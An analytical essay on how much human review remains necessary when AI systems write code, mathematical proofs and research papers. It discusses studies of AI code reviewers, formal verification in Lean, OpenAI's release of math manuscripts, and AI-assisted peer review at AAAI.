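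An AI reviewer can look for faults that the tests miss. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, 90 agent-written patches for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but by a stricter standard 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort and could run the code. Depending on the model and the effort, the reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches. They rejected the patch in 27 of the 315 reviews of correct patches (8.6%).

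Even this low false alarm rate produces many mistaken rejections, because most patches that reach a reviewer in this way are correct. The stricter tests reject about 17% of the Django patches that pass the usual ones, so out of 1,000 such patches, about 167 would be wrong and 833 correct. At the average rates for the nine settings, an AI reviewer would reject 69 of the wrong patches and 71 of the correct ones, so about half of its rejections would be mistakes. Of the 860 patches it accepted, 98 would be wrong. The share of wrong patches would fall from 17% to 11%, which is a real improvement but not enough for a team to stop checking code where an error would do serious harm.

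The models may be better than this suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter tests may require something that wasn't in the original bug report, and a reviewer could reasonably have accepted those patches. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews code in this way, but that gives them little reason to understate how well such reviews work. Even the reviews by Opus cost only about nine cents each on average, so price isn't the obstacle.

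### Defects that people miss and defects that machines miss

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced user-reported bugs in open-source Python projects back to the PRs that introduced them, then had AI systems review 174 of those PRs. The best systems found the known bug in about a third of cases. When allowed to criticize and revise their own reviews, the two strongest models found 46% to 49% of the severe bugs and about 26% of the moderate ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judged the tool by how sensible its comments sounded could badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

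A third is a better result than it seems, because all of these bugs had already got past the project's own checks, as in Anthropic's retrospective test. The models Pereira and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2, are also older than those Shen and colleagues used. However, the task may have been easier because an AI model first excluded bugs from the test that it classified as impossible for a reviewer to infer from the code.

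People also find problems that machines miss. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on 446 PRs that changed instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. Two people compared each AI review with the concerns that human reviewers had raised on the same PR, and the paper concluded that AI cannot catch what human reviewers do. What belongs in these files depends heavily on what the team wants, so the conclusion may not apply to ordinary code.

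If human and machine reviewers each catch defects the other misses, a team that wants fewer defects should use both. But a second reviewer adds work unless its comments save more time than they take to check. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared AI reviewers' comments with a reference set of 1,505 issues. In its most thorough configurations, Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the issues, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one. The paper's own tool found 12% to 20% of the issues, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one.

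If a person needs two minutes to check a comment, finding each matching issue takes almost 27 minutes of checking at a match rate of 7.5%, and less than seven minutes at 30%. Some unmatched comments may have been correct but missing from the reference set, so the checking time per correct comment is probably lower in both cases. A team with few reviewer hours might still prefer the tool that finds less, but a team responsible for medical records might accept the extra checking because a missed defect could be far worse than losing half an hour.

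### An experiment that could settle the question

Neither the survey nor the Copilot study assigned AI reviewers at random, so busy people may have sought them out. A large company could turn on machine review for a random half of its teams for six months. It would have to randomize whole teams instead of individual PRs, because extra submissions lengthen the queue for everyone on a team. It would then compare the number of PRs, the share that people reviewed, the minutes they spent reviewing, and the defects that surfaced over the following year. The minutes should include the time that reviewers and authors spend on the machine's comments, so that work moved from reviewers to authors isn't counted as a reduction in work.

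Meta's experiment on naming individual reviewers shows that a trial of this size is feasible. The company would need to measure working time as well as delay, because only delay clearly fell in that experiment.

Two smaller experiments within the teams that have machine review could separate its effects:

- For a random set of PRs, the company hides the machine's comments from the human reviewer. The difference in reviewing time shows whether the comments shorten human review.
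- For a random half of low-risk PRs that the machine approves, the company merges the change without human review, while a person also reviews the other half. A comparison of later defects shows whether the machine can safely replace the person.

The comparison between teams would show only whether machine review leads employees to submit more. To learn how outside contributors respond, open-source projects would need to run a similar trial and announce which of them use an AI reviewer. Researchers would also have to check whether contributors had merely moved from one project to another.

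Machine review reduces the burden if people spend less total time reviewing and later defects don't rise. Reviewing time per PR might instead fall while the total stays the same because more PRs arrive. A company might be happy with that, since it would get more changes for the same reviewing hours, but a volunteer maintainer would have no more free time than before.

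## What changes in quality and understanding when people review less

At the company with the mandate, people commented on a shrinking share of pull requests (PRs), but the revert rate stayed flat. Someone who agrees with Monperrus could conclude that the missing reviews would have added little, while someone who agrees with Lamb would expect the harm to appear later, when the project needs a redesign and nobody knows the code well enough to attempt one. Researchers disagreed about what human review contributes long before coding agents existed.

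### Two older answers

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, two toolkits for graphics and image analysis. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They also measured coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, and participation, how much reviewers got involved. After accounting for other predictors of defects, such as component size and earlier defects, they estimated that poor coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component and poor participation with up to five.

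Silent approvals count toward coverage but involve hardly any discussion, so participation is the more relevant measure for them. Coverage had a statistically significant link with defects in only two of the four releases, perhaps because more than 95% of changes had been reviewed in three of them, leaving few unreviewed changes to compare. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) also linked reviewers' expertise to quality in a longer version of the work, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*.

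Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about maintainability. They argue that reviews often fail to find defects serious enough to block a change, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

Both papers can be right because they count different things. As Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out, the share of comments that concern defects does not measure the share of defects that reviewers find. Suppose reviewers write 1,000 comments, and 150 of them each identify a different real defect. Review caught three-quarters of the defects if the changes contained 200, but only a tenth if they contained 1,500. Comments on maintainability may also prevent later defects, because people make fewer mistakes in code they can follow.

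Czerwonka and colleagues also found that code authors considered 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites studies that found more defects after release when reviewers had less experience or knew the project less well. A team that rarely reviews may therefore get less out of the reviews it still does.

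However, the link between review and defects is fragile. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and on Google's Chrome browser in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* The apparent effect of review varied between releases and depended on which other variables the model included. Leaving review out of their Qt models reduced the share of variation in defects explained only from 62% to 61% for one release and from 66% to 64% for the next. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

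This doesn't show that review is useless. The earlier defects may have come from years of careless review, in which case a model that accounts for them would hide part of review's effect. Chrome also requires a review of every change, so neither it nor Qt can show what happens when about a third of changes skip human review, as they did at the company with the mandate. In both projects, people wrote the changes and presumably knew how they worked, whereas the reviewer of an agent's change may be the first person to understand it.

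### Three studies of AI-assisted code

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly data from 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, an AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025 with data from 1,380 similar projects that had not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, and the code's measured complexity rose by 42%. Both increases lasted.

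Much of the extra complexity came from faster growth. In a second model that tracks each project's growth more closely, adopters' code was only 9% more complex than that of comparable projects.

The paper says that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines it later adds by 64.5%, but this appears to be a calculation error. The published coefficient is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, and 2 to the power of −0.718 is 0.61, so the reduction should be about 39%. By the same calculation, the 42% rise in complexity would reduce later output by about 22%, far too little to cancel the initial gain. He and colleagues also doubt that complexity alone explains the slowdown, and suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

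The study measures the adoption of an AI tool, so it can't isolate the effect of less review. Many of these projects had little review to begin with, since the median project had three contributors and 18 pull requests in its whole history. The data also end in August 2025, so they don't cover today's agents.

AI can also lead experienced people to review more. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022, which includes the limited first release of GitHub Copilot. That release officially supported only five programming languages, so the researchers compared developers who used those languages with those who used others. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more PRs and made 19% fewer commits, while the least active made 43.5% more commits.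 Three of the five researchers later wrote the study of Copilot's reviewer.

Authors also added 2.4% more follow-up commits to their PRs after submitting them. The researchers treat this as a sign of growing technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. But corrections during review remove problems before the merge, so the extra commits may mean that reviewers were catching problems. The study looks at the availability of an early AI tool, at a time when experienced developers were reviewing more, so it can't show what happens when they review less. It does suggest that they wrote less of their own code because they were reviewing more.

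*Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professionals, comes closest to isolating the effect of AI authorship. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, a randomized trial, new developers extended those solutions without AI. The experiment found no systematic difference between how easily the new developers could work with code written with AI and code written without it.

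This is good evidence that AI assistance doesn't by itself make code harder to maintain. However, the experiment covers one feature per developer, and a person took part in writing every solution. It didn't vary the amount of review or let months of unread changes build up. Its result is also compatible with the Cursor study's, because a single AI-assisted feature may be about as easy to extend as any other, while projects that use AI accumulate more code and therefore more complexity.

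### What a team knows about its own code

Defect counts and complexity scores describe the code, but a project can also deteriorate in ways they don't measure. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) separates technical debt from two other kinds. Cognitive debt is a loss of understanding among the people responsible for the system. Intent debt is the absence or erosion of a written account of the goals, reasons and constraints that guide how the system changes.

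Suppose a calendar program starts the week on Sunday for one customer because that customer's payroll system requires it. If a reviewer asks about the exception and the author explains it in the PR, the reason is on record. If the reviewer approves the change without asking, only the author may know the reason. A year later, an agent removes the exception as clutter, and all the tests pass because no one else knew to write one for that requirement.

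Even without human review, a team can avoid this kind of intent debt by requiring authors to write down the reason for each change. But it has to be the real reason, and an agent with no information about the payroll system can still write a plausible one. Cognitive debt is harder to avoid, because a written explanation helps only if somebody reads it. The paper argues that a team can't recover its lost understanding when the record of intent is missing, and that each round of AI-assisted development makes the problem worse.

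Developers report similar worries. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, had a language model label a sample of 3,100, and used the labels to build a theory of how 26 factors influence one another. According to the theory, people who review superficially understand less of the code, which makes their next review worse. Reviewers also lose skill if they spend less time writing code.

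According to the theory, mentoring also suffers, because a senior developer's comments on one PR shape how a junior colleague approaches later ones. An AI reviewer can also explain a mistake to a beginner, but then the senior developer doesn't learn what the beginner finds difficult.

The theory predicts that reviewers who concentrate on intent and architecture will understand the code less well, even if they pay close attention. This applies directly to Anthropic's Scion team, which reviews changes for their intent without reading every line. The engineers could reply that they don't need the details as long as an agent can explain the code on request. That may be true, but a team should check it before an outage forces someone to rely on the explanation.

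The theory is based on opinions, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Vendors wrote some of the documents, and language models may have written others. Researchers disagree on whether people are reviewing less. In GitHub data from Agarwal and colleagues, the share of agent-written PRs merged without human review had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones by early 2026. But they also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both results can be true if more PRs get a review and each review becomes shallower.

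### What to measure, and for how long

If a company merges a random half of its low-risk PRs without human review, it can learn whether defects rise, but not what happens to the team's knowledge, because the same developers keep reading the other half. To test that, it would have to stop human review in randomly chosen parts of its code, keep it in the rest, and follow both for at least two years, by which time some of the people who knew the code at the start will probably have left. A short trial would mislead. In the Cursor projects, the gain in speed lasted only two months, while the added complexity remained.

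The company would need to record several things in both parts of the code:

- How many serious defects each change causes within a year, including defects that a colleague repaired without reverting the change.
- How long a developer who didn't write the code takes to diagnose a fault in it. The company could test this every six months, with and without AI help.
- Whether anyone can find the true reason for a change made a year earlier. The person who asked for the change could confirm the answer.
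- How long new developers take to write review comments that authors find as useful as those of experienced colleagues. Developers whose own code area has no human review could take this test on sample changes.
- How many working hours and how much AI spending similar new features require.

Most teams are too small to learn much from their own defects. Suppose one reviewed change in 100 causes a serious defect, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 in 100 at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 7,700 changes in each of two groups. Ten engineers who each opened 2.7 PRs a day, Mergify's rate, would take more than two years to open that many. The company with the mandate averaged about 7,000 PRs a month, so it would need a little over two months, plus the year for defects to surface. Both would need more changes if they randomly assigned whole parts of the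 code to the groups instead of individual changes, because defects tend to cluster.

Reduced review would look safe if, after two years, the rate of serious defects had stayed within a margin the company set in advance, and developers diagnosed faults and added features as quickly as they did in the reviewed code. A clear rise in serious defects would alone justify bringing review back, without waiting for the other results.

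The results would be hardest to interpret if the defect rate stayed steady but the team took longer to diagnose defects. The software would still work, but the team would depend more and more on agents to explain it. That may be acceptable for an internal tool that can be down for a day. It is a much greater risk for a system that holds medical records, where the team has to understand a leak quickly enough to stop it.

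## Whether the limit also holds for proofs, papers and AI research

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, whereas software tests can miss errors. If machine checking can lift the limit that human review places on output, it should do so first in mathematics. Scientific papers and AI research are harder to check by machine because much of what reviewers judge has no agreed test.

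### What a proof checker can settle

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check them. Without a formal proof, experts have to check the argument themselves. An OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says it is hard to establish whether such attempts are correct without expert review.

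A formal proof shows that the formal statement is true, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose someone means to write a theorem about odd primes but types "even primes greater than 2". No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean will accept a proof that they are all perfect squares, even though it doesn't show anything about odd primes.

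Checking a theorem's formal statement can be far quicker than checking its proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses a result by an OpenAI model on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The paper presenting the result has 199 pages, but the formal statement in Lean has nine lines. It uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery. Someone who only wants to know whether the result is true can read those nine lines, check the definitions and let Lean check the proof.

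### 722 manuscripts in one day

That result was part of OpenAI's October 6, 2026 release of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, people still had to check the arguments in about 216 families.

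OpenAI had been more cautious with a smaller release in August than it was with the October manuscripts. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a 249-page document containing ten results, each with a formal proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI staff took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. OpenAI described the October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors.

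The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error.

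thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, argues that the model must be good at verifying its own work, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found a lot more. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are indeed only 2.4% of the total. But this argument is only as strong as the reading behind it, and mathematicians' own accounts suggest that they had read little of the release.

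Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean, a proof checker, can't pick out the relevant manuscripts. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long.

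Other mathematicians had trouble with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A mathematician at Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. Mathematicians evidently read these manuscripts because they came from OpenAI, despite their presentation, much as maintainers once read a clear pull request because its clarity suggested a serious author.

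Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have cut the initial batch to about 156 families and excluded the withdrawn papers. It would also have limited the damage from errors in results that other results rely on. For example, the release's 62-page answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the release. Nobody had confirmed those two results when Leech and colleagues wrote about the answer.

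Four days after the release, they also reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On November 29, Infobae still put the share with formal proofs at about 42%, although most of its material dated from October. Public checking has progressed furthest on a few famous problems.

### Valid proofs that leave people with work

One of them is the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. Four weeks after OpenAI announced the solution, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to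 mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but the formal check does not show that the written proof, which people would read, is correct.

Another prize problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory is mathematically sound. The company brought together five outside physicists, who spent about two weeks assessing it. They confirmed that the roughly million-line formal proof corresponded to the problem. But they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

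Others doubt that the theorem is the one the prize calls for. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, points out that the official description excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results. According to the post, OpenAI produced this kind. The disagreement is over what the question requires, not the steps that Lean checked, so people who understand the question have to resolve it.

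Checking went much faster for the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Within about a day, two organizations that support Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers and used an inert copy of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code. One person reading 500 lines an hour, the fastest rate recommended for reading software after the Cisco study, would need 34,000 hours to read the proof, or about 17 years of full-time work.

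Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it. Lean has nearly removed human review as a limit on deciding whether a theorem is true, at least when experts agree on how to state it.

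Understanding the proof takes longer. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and mathematicians expect to spend months looking for insights in the code. They have long valued the problem partly because they thought a solution would require new methods. If they can't extract those methods, they will learn little beyond the fact that the hypothesis is true, which most of them already believed.

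Some projects have already moved people away from checking individual contributions. Lean Pool, a collection of 129 formalization projects with about 900,000 lines, uses fixed rules and AI judgment instead of Mathlib's demanding human review so that it can grow faster, according to Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages. Reservoir's *Tau Ceti* describes another library as an experiment. AI systems write everything in it, while people direct and review the plans for what to formalize. These people decide which mathematics is worth having in a reusable form, which a proof checker cannot do.

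### AI reviews for 22,977 papers

The conclusions of most scientific papers can't be formally proved because they rest on experiments and interpretation. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 for 2025. Its review committee grew even faster, nearly tripling to over 28,000 people, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). But recruiting so widely brings in less experienced reviewers, and tripling the committee again would take about 84,000 people.

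The conference also gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached the full review stage one clearly labeled AI review, alongside at least two human reviews. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, and it could run code and search the web. It then drafted, criticized and revised its review. The organizers inspected the output for the first 30% of papers before letting the system finish the rest. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

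The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. Senior committee members read them together with the human reviews and decided which papers would advance to a second round. Those papers got more human reviews, the authors responded, and the committee discussed the papers and made the final decisions.

In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantage was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. The table shows answers to questions about the AI reviews alone, with neutral answers left out.

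| Statement about the AI review | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| It found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human reviewer would likely have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
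| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

Only about 2,000 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors want suggestions for improving their papers, while committee members have to decide whether to accept them. Few committee members said the AI review had affected their view.

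Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in 783 copies of published papers. The full system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on correctness, at 76%, and worst on significance, at 45%. AI models planted the errors and judged whether the reviews had caught them, so the exact rates may not carry over to real mistakes. But the pattern fits the most common complaint in the survey's written comments, that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly.

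The trial didn't measure whether anyone saved time, and its design makes a saving unlikely. People wrote as many reviews as before and had one more to read, often a long one. If three committee members spent five minutes each on every AI review, the total would be over 5,700 hours. That time may have been well spent if it led to better decisions, but the trial didn't test that either.

AI review could save labor if it came first and people then spent less time on papers with obvious faults. Xu and colleagues cite a proposal for this by Bana and colleagues, whose model suggests that it could make decisions faster and more accurate under certain conditions. They also cite Baumann and colleagues, who found that authors can raise their papers' AI review scores by having AI superficially rewrite the papers. AAAI avoided this problem by leaving scores out of its AI reviews, but a conference that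 used AI reviews to filter papers would face it.

### Research that agents lead

AI laboratories use agents to run experiments as well as to write code, and the information they publish about this is self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate. The percentage does not show how much supervision the work gets, since a person might check every experiment or only read the final summary.

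OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This count leaves out unsuccessful tasks, but under the earlier formula for labor per approved decision, any time people spent on those also counts toward the labor per success.

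An outside test is less encouraging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and produced working code, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The original authors may also have been attached to their own approach, though they knew the questions better than anyone.

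Human review may still limit output in AI research, even when a computer can check the results. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a test score from 70 to 74. A computer can rerun the experiment and confirm both numbers. A reviewer still has to ask whether the agent tuned the old method as carefully as the new one, and whether the test measures the ability the researchers wanted to study. Another agent could look into both questions, but somebody would then have to judge its answer.

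### How much work is left for people

Even in mathematics, a perfect proof checker would leave referees a fixed amount of work per result. Suppose, as an invented example, that a referee spends 16 hours following a proof's steps and four judging the statement, its novelty and its importance. At 20 hours each, 372 results would take 7,440 hours. If all of them had formal proofs, only the judging would remain, which would take 1,488 hours, and by Amdahl's law no better proof checker could reduce that further. If a model then produced five times as many results, the total would return to 7,440 hours. The four hours would have to shrink too before people could keep up with unlimited output.

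Mathematicians can at least leave most verified theorems unread until someone needs them, even if that is ten years later, because an unread theorem does no harm. A conference, however, has to choose among its papers by a deadline. An AI laboratory uses one result to decide on the next experiment, so if it accepts a wrong result unread, the mistake carries into later work, just as OpenAI's sign error spread from one manuscript to two others.
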